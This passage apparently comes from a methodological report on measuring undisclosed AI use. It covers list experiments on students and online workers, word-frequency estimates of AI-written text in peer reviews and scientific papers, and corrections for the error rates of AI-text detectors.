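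The standard error depends on how much the counts vary. Let V be the variance of the counts in the four-statement group (their average squared distance from the mean), p the prevalence and n the number of people in each group. If AI use is unrelated to the harmless statements, the standard error is the square root of

[2V + p(1 − p)]/n.

In the table, V is 1.0, so with 500 people in each group the standard error is 6.6 percentage points, about twice that of the crosswise design. The 95% interval runs from 17% to 43%. Nine tenths of the variance comes from the four non-sensitive statements.

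A list experiment this noisy can easily fail to show that people lie. If the researcher also asks the four-statement group directly and gets 20%, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 6.9 points. She would need about 3,700 reviewers to have an 80% chance of finding a gap of that size statistically significant.

### The two assumptions and a test

Blair and Imai set out two assumptions behind the subtraction. The first, called no design effect, is that adding the sensitive statement does not change how many of the harmless statements people count. People may lie about the harmless statements, as long as they would count the same number of them with either list. The second is that people count the sensitive statement truthfully.

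A design effect can arise when the AI statement makes people uneasy about the whole list. Suppose one in ten of the reviewers for whom at least one statement on the longer list is true reports one fewer than the true number. The estimate then falls from 30% to 21%, almost as low as the estimate from asking directly.

Blair and Imai devised a test for whether the extra statement changes people's answers to the other statements. If it doesn't, adding it either leaves a person's honest count the same or raises it by one. The longer list should therefore produce no more zeros than the shorter one, and in the table the longer list produces 35 and the shorter one 50. The same reasoning gives an upper and a lower limit at every other count. If the results fall outside any of these limits by more than chance can explain, the extra statement has changed the other answers.

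They applied the test to the first list experiment in political science, a 1991 survey that asked Americans how many of several things upset them. The sensitive statement was about a black family moving in next door. Among white respondents, 3.0% of those who saw the longer list counted zero, against 1.3% of those who saw the shorter one. The test rejected the assumption of no design effect, which casts doubt on the survey's estimate that 6.8% were upset. The test did not reject the assumption for a second sensitive statement, about affirmative action.

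Passing the test proves little, however. The uneasy reviewers who report one fewer item would raise the number of zeros on the longer list from 35 to 46, still below the limit of 50, and would break none of the other limits. The test would therefore miss them at any sample size. Blair and Imai also found in simulations that the test had no power in some situations, however many people took part. They warn researchers not to treat a pass as evidence that the assumption holds.

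### Choosing the harmless statements

Six reviewers in the table count five on the longer list, which reveals to the researcher that they used AI. If all six say four instead to hide this, the estimate falls to 28.8%. Researchers call this a ceiling effect.

A floor effect occurs at the other end of the scale. None of the harmless statements apply to fifteen of the AI users, so their truthful answer is one. That answer doesn't show that they used AI, because 98 non-users also give it, but it may feel like an admission. If all fifteen answer zero instead, the estimate falls by another 3 points. An answer of zero also reveals that someone did not use AI, which could worry an employee whose company expects its staff to use it.

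Badly chosen statements make these effects much larger. Suppose each harmless statement is true of only one reviewer in twenty. Then 122 of the 150 AI users on the longer list have no other true statement to count, and two thirds of the people who honestly answer "one" are users. If a third of those 122 answer "zero" instead, the estimate drops to 22%. The survey would look precise, with a standard error of only 3.4 points, but it would give respondents little protection.

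Blair and Imai recommend statements that tend not to be true of the same people, so that few respondents count all or none. For example, reviewers who work for several journals may be less likely to turn down invitations. This also reduces the standard error by making the counts vary less, but some variation is needed to hide each person's answer. If the list consisted of two pairs of exact opposites, everyone who saw four statements would count two, and a count of three on the longer list would prove AI use.

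### Double lists and placebo statements

In a double list experiment, everyone answers two different lists. Half the sample sees the sensitive statement on list A and the other half sees it on list B, so each group is the comparison group for the other, as *Novel approaches to estimating abortion incidence* explains. The researcher then averages the two estimates. With two lists like the one above, the standard error falls from 6.6 to 4.7 points. A single list would need 2,000 reviewers to match that. If the counts on the two lists have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 3.5 points, because part of the variation between people cancels out.

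List experiments require more work from respondents. *Can you repeat the question?*, which reports on a survey that used a double list, notes that people must search their memory and keep count at the same time. It describes the evidence that list experiments reduce underreporting as mixed.

Careless answers bias a list experiment much as they bias the crosswise design. People who pick a number at random will average 2.0 if they choose from zero to four and 2.5 if they choose from zero to five. That difference of 0.5 looks like a prevalence of 50%. If 10% of people answer this way, the reviewers' 30% again becomes 32%.

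A placebo statement removes the upward part of this bias. The researcher gives the comparison group a fifth statement that is true of nobody, such as "I reviewed more than 500 papers last month." Both groups now choose from the same range of numbers, so random answers add nothing to the difference. They still shrink it, so the estimate would be 27%. A placebo can also show whether list length alone changes the counts. Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, used one in list experiments on language models instead of people and found no effect of length.

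### Cheating with ChatGPT in Vietnam

Nguyen and Goto surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Everyone saw four harmless statements about serving on the class management board, getting a top mark, planning to take summer courses and planning to do a master's degree. One group of 467 also saw "You had cheated in assignments or tests by using the ChatGPT." Another 462 also saw a statement about intending to cheat that way in the future. The remaining 457 saw only the harmless statements, then answered direct questions about whether they had cheated with ChatGPT and whether they intended to.

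The averages were 1.82 for the comparison group and 2.06 for the group that saw the statement about past cheating. The difference gives an estimate of 23.7% for past cheating, with a standard error of 6.8 points and a 95% interval from 10% to 37%. When asked directly, 9.6% admitted cheating. Nguyen and Goto describe the list estimate as almost three times the direct one, although the ratio is closer to two and a half. The gap of 14 points is barely statistically significant, with an interval from just above zero to 28 points. When they adjusted for the students' characteristics and schools, the list estimate fell to 20.4%, and the gap was no longer statistically significant.

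The researchers' checks, including a test for design effects, found no obvious fault. In every group, fewer than 9% of students counted none of the statements and fewer than 5% counted all of them. Ten students counted all five, so the researchers could tell that they had cheated. Because so few chose five, random answering can't have been very common. If careless students spread their answers evenly over the six possible numbers, they made up at most about 13% of the group. At 13%, they would raise the estimate from a true 9.6% to about 15%, so carelessness could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

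The results for intended cheating are harder to interpret. The list experiment estimated that 21.6% of students planned to cheat, and 22.5% said so when asked directly, so students seem to have been open about planning to cheat but not about having done it. Punishment may be the reason, since the university fails students for a first offense and expels them for a repeated one, but doesn't punish plans. The university also sent the survey invitations through its own systems, which probably made students feel less safe confessing directly. But the standard error on the comparison for intended cheating is 7 points, so the survey could have missed a sizable gap.

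The estimates for smaller groups are too noisy to use. Among women in their first two years, the list estimate was minus 10%, with a standard error of almost 13 points. Nguyen and Goto still advise universities to monitor male students and older ethnic-majority students more closely. They estimated a 25-point difference between men and women, but it was significant only at the 10% level.

### Cheating with AI in Britain

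Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, got very similar results. He recruited students in August 2024 through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. One group of 616 saw six harmless statements, including one about wearing glasses for reading. A second group of 640 saw the same six plus "I used AI tools to cheat on any of my university assessments," which covered the last 12 months. The list estimate was 21.9% (standard error 6.5 points, 95% interval 9% to 35%). When asked directly, 8.9% said they had cheated.

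Newton calls this a modified list experiment because the students with the shorter list then answered the sensitive question directly, as respondents had in Vietnam. The direct question doesn't affect the list estimate, but it provides a direct figure from similar students and shows who is willing to admit cheating. Students with the longer list weren't asked the direct question. Blair and Imai warn that having just read the sensitive statement may influence how people answer that question.

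A more ambitious version gives everyone both a list and a direct question. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) shows that researchers can then test the method's assumptions. Among people who openly admit the behavior, adding the sensitive statement to the list should raise the average count by exactly one, because the statement is true of all of them if they are honest.

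Newton's direct question also let students say that they had used AI tools but didn't know whether it was cheating, and another 9.4% chose this answer. The list had no such option, so these students had to decide whether to count the statement as true. If all of them did, honest answers would produce a list estimate of about 18%, and only 4 points of the original 13-point gap would remain. Much of the apparent concealment may therefore be uncertainty about the word "cheat."

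To protect students at the extremes, Newton merged two answers on the longer list into "0 or 7" and counted everyone who chose it as a zero. This probably introduced little error, since only one student in the comparison group counted all six harmless statements. He opened the two surveys in alternating batches of about 100 instead of assigning students individually, so the groups may have differed in ways that affect the harmless counts. In the pilot, many students misunderstood the task and answered "five" instead of "one" when only the fifth statement on a practice list was true. Newton reworded the question and discarded the pilot's list data.

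He also applies the 21.9% to all 2.94 million students in the UK, which gives almost 650,000 cheats. Based on the standard error alone, the number could be anywhere from about 270,000 to a million.

### AI help in paid online studies

Sehgal and colleagues ran the most recent and most careful of these experiments in July 2026. They gave double lists to 1,996 Prolific workers and asked another 504 directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a Prolific study. They ran two pilots to choose the harmless statements, and respondents first had to count correctly in a worked example. All the statements concerned Prolific studies, so the one about AI did not stand out as it would among statements on unrelated topics.

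The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2% (95% interval 9.7% to 18.7%), compared with 11.3% from the direct question. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data make a gap of more than about 8 points unlikely. The question also covered help that a study allowed, so these workers had less to admit than students who had to say they had cheated.

Yet both figures may be far too low. Sehgal and colleagues also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68% had used it on at least one study. About 63% of the people in the survey were also weekly users. If they used ChatGPT on studies at the same rate as the 408, at least 43% of the survey sample had used AI on a study, three times the list estimate.

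The two groups are not strictly comparable. The 408 workers had submitted more than 1,700 studies each on average, which gave them many chances to use AI at least once. An AI model also judged which chats had helped with a study, and over so many submissions even rare mistakes could misclassify a non-user as a user. Forgetting is also a likely cause, because ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions. A list experiment can make people less afraid to answer, but it can't remind them of something they did once two years ago. Forgetting would affect a question about the last month less than one about whether they had ever used AI.

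### From students to professionals

There appears to be no published list experiment on AI use by researchers, clinicians or engineers. *General practitioners' opinions of generative artificial intelligence in the UK* surveyed 1,005 family doctors using self-reports, and notes that some may not have disclosed their use. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025) describes an "indirect-elicitation" survey of 214 academics, but the survey was not a list experiment and included only people who had already used AI for work. *Unveiling the Use of AI Tools for Written Assignments among Students* (Bazer, 2025) is a registered plan for two list experiments with 600 students in the Philippines. The registry entry lists the study as in development and gives no results.

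A correction factor taken from the student surveys could be badly wrong for other groups. In both Vietnam and Britain, the list estimate was about 2.5 times the direct one. Among the Prolific workers it was only 1.3 times, which suggests that the factor depends heavily on what people have to admit. Multiplying by 2.5 would turn the invented reviewers' direct estimate of 20% into 50%, when the truth is 30%. It would also give a prevalence above 100% for any group in which more than 40% openly admit AI use.

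The word "cheating" is another obstacle, because respondents must judge their behavior as well as report it. In Newton's survey, 81% of students had used an AI tool in the past year, while the list experiment estimated that 22% had cheated. Students' comments showed that they defined cheating differently. One student with dyslexia had AI turn research notes into first drafts, then rewrote them, and called this cheating. Another had ChatGPT write an essay plan and did not consider it cheating. Selwyn (2026), in *Academic (mis)uses of GenAI*, quotes a respondent to an anonymous survey of academics: "I question if I'm cheating somehow?" For professionals, a statement that names a specific act would be much easier to interpret.

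Where employers push AI, some professionals may exaggerate their use while others hide it. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) deals with list experiments in which some groups overreport and others underreport. These errors can cancel out in overall estimates from direct questions, so researchers would have to compare the direct and list estimates separately for each group, such as junior and senior engineers. With 500 engineers in a group, the list estimate would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

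Many professions are too small for list experiments to be very useful. Among 200 surgeons, a list estimate of 30% would have a 95% interval from about 1% to 59%.

With a large enough sample, researchers could measure undisclosed use as well as total use. They would need a comparison group and two treatment groups, as in Vietnam. One treatment group would see "I used AI to write part of a review last month," and the other would see the same statement with "and did not tell the editor" added. Responses from the second treatment group would be used to estimate the prevalence of undisclosed use. Splitting 1,000 reviewers three ways would raise the standard error of each estimate to about 8 percentage points.

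## Estimating the AI share of text from word frequencies

Researchers can estimate AI use from text that people have already submitted, without the cooperation that surveys require. AI models use certain words more often than people do. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) found that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, reviewers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, used "commendable" about ten times as often per sentence as before and "meticulous" about 35 times as often. These words can't prove that AI wrote a given sentence, because people used them long before ChatGPT, but their frequency across thousands of documents gives an estimate of how much of the text came from AI.

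### One marker word

Suppose a marker word appears in 1% of the sentences that people write and in 8% of those that AI writes. In a new batch of reviews, it appears in 2.05%. If a is the share of sentences that AI wrote, the expected frequency of the word is

(1 − a) × 1% + a × 8%,

which equals 2.05% when a is 15%. To get there directly, subtract the human rate from the observed rate (1.05 points) and divide by the difference between the AI and human rates (7 points).

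This is the same calculation as in a randomized response survey, with the marker word in place of the telling answer. The survey's designer sets the odds, but here the researcher has to estimate the word's rates in human and AI text from reference text, which is text known to be written by people or by AI. Any error in those rates carries over to the result.

### The mixture estimator

Liang and colleagues extended this calculation to many words at once. Their human reference text was about 40,000 reviews from the ICLR conferences of 2018 to 2022. They generated the AI reference text by having GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, write reviews from papers and reviewing instructions. They then measured how often each adjective appeared in the sentences of each collection.

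These frequencies give two probabilities for any new sentence x: P(x) if a person wrote it and Q(x) if AI did. P(x) is the product of the human probabilities of all the adjectives in the sentence and the human probabilities that all the other adjectives are absent. In an invented example with only two adjectives, "commendable" appears in 1% of human sentences and 8% of AI sentences, and "intricate" in 0.5% and 3%. A sentence with both words is 48 times as probable if AI wrote it. A sentence with neither is about 1.1 times as probable if a person did. Most sentences contain neither word, so a single sentence is usually very weak evidence of who wrote it.

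The final step is to find the share a that maximizes the sum, over all sentences in the corpus, of

log[(1 − a)P(x) + aQ(x)].

Setting a too low makes sentences full of marker words look too improbable, and setting it too high does the same to plain sentences. The best value balances these two effects, and with a single marker word it is 15%, as before. The method finds this value without classifying any particular sentence as human-written or AI-written.

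For practical reasons, the procedure multiplies the probabilities as if words occurred independently, which they don't. Liang and colleagues removed technical terms and used adjectives, which gave more stable results than other parts of speech. They also preferred to analyze sentences rather than whole reviews. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, explains that reviewers are more likely to generate parts of a review with AI than all of it, and that analyzing whole reviews slightly overestimates the AI share.

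The team tested the estimator on mixtures of human and AI reviews with known AI shares from 0% to 25%. The error never exceeded 2.4 percentage points. With no AI text, the estimates were 1.6% for ICLR, 1.8% for NeurIPS (another machine-learning conference) and 2.4% for CoRL (a robotics conference), so an estimate of 2% is not evidence of AI use. At a true share of 25%, the ICLR estimate was 23.3%. The team did not test higher shares, though researchers now report levels well above 25%. If the same pattern continued, the estimate for a true share of 80% would be about 71%.

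The first results describe the year after ChatGPT's release. Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 6.5% of review sentences at CoRL 2023, 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023, 10.6% at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. They found no significant rise in reviews for the Nature journals. The EMNLP estimate had a 95% interval of only half a point either way, but it fell to 11.7% when the team used adverbs instead of adjectives, a change about ten times as large as the margin for sampling error.

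Comparisons between groups of reviews at the same conference are more reliable than the estimated shares themselves, because both groups are measured against the same reference text. Estimated AI use was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in reviews from people who reported low confidence in their judgment.

### When the reference text is out of date

If reviewers have switched to newer models that use the marker word in only 4% of sentences instead of 8%, the same observed frequency of 2.05% implies an AI share of 35% (1.05 divided by 3). A researcher who still used the old reference text would report 15%, less than half the true figure. More data would not help, because the error comes from the outdated reference text and not from the observed frequency.

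Two research teams applied mixture models to computer-science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated an AI share of 35% and the other 18%. Each team had generated its own AI reference text. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), who cite both estimates in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, attribute the gap to the choice of models and prompts.

The best evidence of drift over time comes from *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026), which counted 38 marker words in 207,111 papers. For their sample of AI-assisted text, Saad and Ting used 392 papers whose authors acknowledged using a language model, rather than generating text themselves, and they remeasured the markers in those papers every quarter. AI-assisted papers used marker words at 3.5 times the human rate in 2023 and 1.5 times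 by 2026.

A drop of that size would make an estimator with fixed reference text greatly underestimate AI use. Saad and Ting put the share of AI-assisted papers in the first half of 2026 at 87%. If 87% of papers use marker words at 1.5 times the human rate, the overall rate is about 1.44 times the human rate. A researcher who still assumed a factor of 3.5 would conclude that only about 17% of papers were AI-assisted, and might report that AI use had fallen sharply.

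Calibrating on papers that acknowledge AI use keeps the reference text current, but it assumes that AI users who disclose their use write like those who don't. Saad and Ting's estimate for 2025 rises by 22 percentage points if papers by users who disclose have twice the marker excess of papers by users who don't, and falls by 4 points if they have half as much. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because the users who don't disclose are the people the method is used to count.

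### The excess-word method

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) used no AI reference text. It examined 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from the PubMed database and compared how many contained each word with how many would have if earlier trends had continued. The idea came from studies of the COVID-19 pandemic that compared deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

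A word's projected frequency for 2024 was its 2022 frequency plus twice its rise from 2021 to 2022, or just its 2022 frequency if it had become less common. The projection left out 2023 data because ChatGPT could already have affected it. The share of 2024 abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected.

This gap is a lower bound on the share of abstracts that AI helped to write. Let h be the projected share of texts containing the word if nobody used AI, m the share of AI-assisted texts that contain it, and o the observed share. Then

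o = (1 − a)h + am, so a = (o − h)/(m − h).

Without AI reference text, m is unknown, but it can't exceed 1. Replacing m with 1 makes the denominator as large as possible and the result as small as possible:

a ≥ (o − h)/(1 − h) ≥ o − h.

The last expression is the gap. It is smaller than *a* because some AI-assisted texts don't contain the word, and others would have contained it anyway.

The bound can fall well below the true share, as it does for the invented journals, where AI was used in 600 of 4,000 reviews, or 15%. If at least one marker word appears in 30% of unassisted reviews and 80% of assisted ones, the observed share across all reviews is 37.5%. The gap between that and the 30% rate in unassisted reviews is 7.5 points, half the true figure. The tighter bound is 10.7%.

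Kobak and colleagues combined marker words in the same way, counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rare words gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights," gave 13.4. They concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. Both figures are minimums, so the true share could be well above 13.5% even though they agree closely. Holzwarth and colleagues later estimated 31% for 2024, using abstracts from PubMed Central, a related archive of open-access papers.

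Comparison with earlier years strongly suggests that AI caused the change. Kobak and colleagues found 454 words with unusually high frequency in 2024, compared with 190 at the height of the pandemic. Nearly all the pandemic words were about subject matter, such as "remdesivir," while nearly all the 2024 words were stylistic, such as "delves." A disease or new research topic would not explain why scientists in every field used such words more often.

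### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Holzwarth and colleagues turned the lower bound into an estimate. If a set of marker words is large enough, almost every AI-assisted text will contain at least one of them, so m is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share. If the set is too large, nearly every human text will contain one of the words too, and the calculation divides by a number close to zero. The team tried sets of different sizes, discarded any with a standard error above 2.5 points, and kept the one that gave the highest bound.

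They applied this to 1.2 million biomedical papers. The table gives their results alongside those for astronomy.

| Text | 2024 | 2025 | Latest period | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, AI used anywhere in the main text | 52% | 77% | 89% (December 2025) | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Biomedical abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% (December 2025) | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Random 255-word passages from biomedical papers | 21% | 36% | 40% (December 2025) | Holzwarth and colleagues |
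| Astronomy papers, main text | 20% | 54% | 87% (first half of 2026) | Saad and Ting |

The 89% and 40% figures come from the same papers in the same month, but differ because the first is a share of papers and the second a share of passages. AI use also varied by section. In December 2025, 68% of passages from discussion sections showed signs of it, compared with 32% from methods sections.

The 89% figure is less reliable than those for abstracts and passages. Saad and Ting applied the same kind of estimator to full astronomy papers, first with marker words and then with words that AI has no reason to favor, such as "galaxy" and "redshift." The marker words gave 47% for 2025, but the neutral words, which should have given zero, gave 51%. Astronomy papers had grown from a median of about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least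 once. Holzwarth and colleagues' projection may have accounted for some of any similar growth in biomedical papers, but that kind of projection did not do so in astronomy. Their 255-word passages don't have this problem, and abstracts are much less prone to it.

Holzwarth and colleagues tested their estimator in a simulation, and its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the true share every time. But the simulation gave the estimator the correct human word frequencies. With real papers, nobody can observe how often people would have used these words in 2025 if AI didn't exist, so the simulation didn't test the most doubtful part of the calculation.

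Saad and Ting avoided the length problem by counting marker words relative to the length of each paper. They also tested different assumptions about how human vocabulary would have changed without AI, because marker words were already becoming more common before 2020. Assuming that trend would have continued, they estimate that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 were AI-assisted, with a 95% interval of 46% to 62%. Assuming it would have stopped in 2020, the estimate is about 80%. The choice between these assumptions, neither of which can be proved, affects the estimate more than random error does in a sample of 207,111 papers. The 2025 estimate was at least 36% in every variation they tried.

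Errors in the projection matter most where human writers already used many of the marker words. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 28% of British papers in 2025 were AI-assisted, compared with 85% of South Korean ones. About 91% of British papers contained at least one marker word in 2022, before AI could have had much effect, and 95% did in 2025. Because so few British papers lacked a marker word, an error of one percentage point in the projected frequency would move the British estimate by roughly 10 points.

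### Human writers change their vocabulary too

Scientists who read AI-assisted papers every day may start writing like them. Suppose humans come to use the marker word from the first example in 1.5% of their sentences, up from 1%, while AI still writes 15% of all sentences and uses the word in 8% of them. The word then appears in 2.48% of all sentences, and a researcher who assumes the old human rate would estimate an AI share of 21%. Human adoption also undermines the excess-word bound, because the gap is a guaranteed minimum only if the projection correctly describes what people would have written.

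Authors who know which words look like AI can delete them. If they remove the marker word from half of the AI sentences that contain it, the word appears in 1.45% of all sentences and the estimate falls to 6%. Authors seem to have done this with "delve". Saad and Ting found that its use in AI-assisted astronomy papers declined after mid-2024, once people saw it as a sign of ChatGPT, while "underscore" and "notably" kept rising. Newer models may also use "delve" less, and word counts can't distinguish a model that avoids a word from an author who deletes it.

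Kobak and colleagues suggest that native English speakers may be better at noticing and removing unnatural words. If so, part of the difference between countries such as Britain and South Korea reflects how well authors remove these words rather than how much they use AI.

The two effects work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Kobak et al. and Holzwarth et al. both expect changes in human vocabulary to be smaller and slower than the direct effect of AI editing. That assumption was safe in 2023, when few papers contained AI text, but it is harder to defend when most of what scientists read contains some. Saad and Ting acknowledge that some of the recent rise in the frequency of ordinary words may come from people picking up the habits of AI prose.

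### Editing, generation and help that leaves no trace

Word frequencies are a poor measure of how much AI contributed to a text. In the first example, AI wrote 15% of sentences from scratch and used the marker word in 8% of them. Now suppose that authors wrote every sentence themselves but had AI polish 30% of them, and that the marker word appears in 4.5% of the polished sentences. The word again appears in 2.05% of all sentences, so the mixture estimator again returns 15%, although AI worked on twice as many sentences and wrote much less of each.

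Liang and colleagues tested their estimator on real reviews. Their estimates barely rose when ChatGPT corrected only spelling and grammar. But when they reduced human reviews to bullet points and had AI expand them into full text, the estimator counted the result as AI-written. So a high estimate does not show whether reviewers read the paper closely, formed their own judgments and left only the phrasing to AI, or never opened the paper.

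The excess-word method separates these cases even less well, because one marker word is enough for a text to be counted. Saad and Ting's method also counts an astronomy paper whose author used a model only to fix the grammar in one section, so their 87% is not the share of papers that AI wrote.

Some AI help leaves no trace in the prose. If 100 of the 300 hypothetical reviewers who used AI only asked it to find flaws in the paper, text analysis would miss all 100. It would also miss scientists who use AI only to write code, analyze data or choose a research question. This is a serious limitation when estimating AI use in technical work, where prose is often a minor part of the output.

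### Labeling single reviews

Some researchers have used the mixture estimator to classify individual reviews as AI-assisted. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) estimated the AI share of each review and paper separately and labeled it AI-assisted if the result was above 0.15. At the latest ICLR studied, 26.65% of reviews and 3.31% of papers were above this cut-off. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used Liang and colleagues' model to identify AI-assisted reviews.

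A single review has few sentences, so chance has a large effect on its estimate. Suppose each of the 4,000 invented reviews has 21 sentences. Humans wrote 3,400 of them entirely, and AI wrote 7 of the 21 sentences in each of the other 600. At least one marker word appears in 10% of human sentences and 50% of AI sentences. Across all 84,000 sentences, the expected frequency is 12%, which gives the correct AI share of 5% with a standard error of only 0.3 points.

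A single review gets an estimate above 0.15 only if at least 4 of its 21 sentences contain marker words. About 15% of reviews written entirely by humans will reach that number by chance, and about 21% of AI-assisted reviews will not reach it.

| | Labeled AI-assisted | Labeled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote a third of the review | 473 | 127 | 600 |
| Entirely human | 517 | 2,883 | 3,400 |
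| All reviews | 990 | 3,010 | 4,000 |

The labels put the AI-assisted share of reviews at 25%, when it is really 15%, and more than half of the reviews labeled AI-assisted are entirely human. The actual estimator uses many adjectives with different probabilities, so it may make fewer errors than the method in this example. But a low error for a whole conference doesn't show that the labels for individual reviews are accurate.

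Length also makes it risky to compare reviews with papers. If an entirely human text had 210 sentences instead of 21, it would cross the same cut-off less than 1% of the time. Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI use is much more common in reviews than in papers. Short texts would produce some of this difference even if AI use were equal, though the conclusion may still be true. The cut-off also leaves out papers with less AI text. An author who used AI for one tenth of a paper counts as a user in the biomedical and astronomy estimates if the markers show it, but probably not in the 3.31%.

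*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) applies the method to individual biomedical papers, estimating an AI share for each from word probabilities calculated in earlier work on preprints. Papers are long enough to reduce the role of chance considerably, but their length does not correct for outdated or unsuitable reference text. Wu and colleagues justify reusing the original model on the grounds that their reviews closely resemble those in the first study. This resemblance supports the human half of the reference text, but the AI half may be outdated because their data run to ICLR 2025, when reviewers had newer language models available. Sharma and colleagues built their AI reference text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and acknowledge that they may have missed text from other companies' models.

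Wrong labels weaken any comparison between the two groups. If the scores given by AI-assisted and human reviewers truly differed by half a point, the errors in the table would shrink the measured difference to about 0.2 points, provided the errors were unrelated to the scores.

Errors in labeling reviews as AI-written may well be related to the scores those reviews give. Many of the adjectives that Liang and colleagues found AI to overuse in reviews are words of praise, such as "commendable," "laudable" and "excellent." A human reviewer who admires a paper will use more of these words, so their review is more likely to be labeled as AI-written. Sharma and colleagues found that reviews with this label gave human-written papers 0.25 points more on average, but some gap of this kind could appear even if nobody had used AI. They also compared reviews of the same paper, but this doesn't solve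 the problem, because the reviewer who likes the paper more will still praise it more. It would be safer to estimate the AI share for whole groups of reviews, such as all those that gave a particular score, using older reviews with the same score as the human reference text.

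## Counting documents with an AI-text detector

The obvious way to estimate prevalence with a detector is to run it on every document and count the flags. In November 2025 Pangram, a company that sells a detector, did this with the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference and announced that 21% were fully AI-generated. Such a count includes some human-written reviews and misses some AI-written ones. Researchers can correct for both errors if they know how often the detector makes each one.

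### From score to flag

Most commercial detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of human text and AI text on similar subjects. The network gives each new document a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the document more closely resembles the AI text. Other detectors, such as the free program Binoculars, use language models to measure how predictable the wording is, and they need no labeled examples.

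*Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that a score of "98% AI-generated" on a student's essay could be taken as the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI. The score alone doesn't establish any of these.

Turning a detector's scores into flags requires choosing a threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages from four AI models. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% of the GPT-4.1 passages. At 0.1, it missed under 0.5% of the GPT-4.1 passages but flagged 0.1% of the human ones. The same threshold can produce very different results with different detectors. At 0.5, an older open-source detector flagged 95% of the human passages.

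Some detectors use two thresholds. EditLens, the Pangram model behind the ICLR figure, estimates how heavily AI has edited a text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) classifies a text as human if it scores below 0.16 on a public version of the model, AI-edited if it scores up to 0.63, and AI-generated above that. Because the score is continuous, the share of documents classified as "AI-generated" depends partly on the choice of threshold.

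### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let p be the prevalence, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. The detector flags a share D of the AI-written documents and a share F of the human-written ones, so the expected flagged share is

q = pD + (1 − p)F,

and solving for p gives

p = (q − F)/(D − F).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It has the same form as the formulas for randomized response and for a single marker word.

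Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If it flags 21% of a journal's reviews, the prevalence is (0.21 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or 22.5%. If it flags 2%, the prevalence is (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or 1.1%. The table shows how these results change if the false-positive rate is really 2%.

| Flagged share | Prevalence if F is 1% | Human-written share of flagged reviews | Prevalence if F is 2% | Human-written share of flagged reviews |
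|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 22.5% | 4% | 21.6% | 7% |
| 2% | 1.1% | 49% | 0% | 100% |

Raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point hardly changes the first estimate but reduces the second to zero, because false positives would then account for every flag. The detection rate matters more when AI use is common. Lowering the detection rate from 90% to 70%, with F still at 1%, would raise the first estimate to 29% and the second to only 1.4%.

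Uncertainty about the error rates also widens the interval. Suppose the detector flags 2% of the journal's 4,000 reviews, and the journal estimated the 1% false-positive rate from 1,000 older reviews. The corrected estimate of 1.1% then has a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2%, even if the detection rate is known exactly. The 1,000 older reviews contribute more of that uncertainty than the 4,000 new ones.

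If researchers don't know the detection rate D, they can set it to 100%. This gives a minimum, (q − F)/(1 − F), much like the lower bound from excess words.

### What Pangram found at ICLR

The original account, Emi's (2025) *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that EditLens sorted the reviews into five categories: fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. The last category contained 15,899 reviews, or 21%. Emi puts the total at 70,000 reviews, presumably a loose rounding, since 15,899 is 21% of about 75,700. Over half of all reviews showed some AI involvement, so at least 29% fell into the three edited categories.

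Later accounts have combined these categories. For example, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes the 21% as reviews that language models "generated or heavily edited," although Emi counted heavily edited reviews separately.

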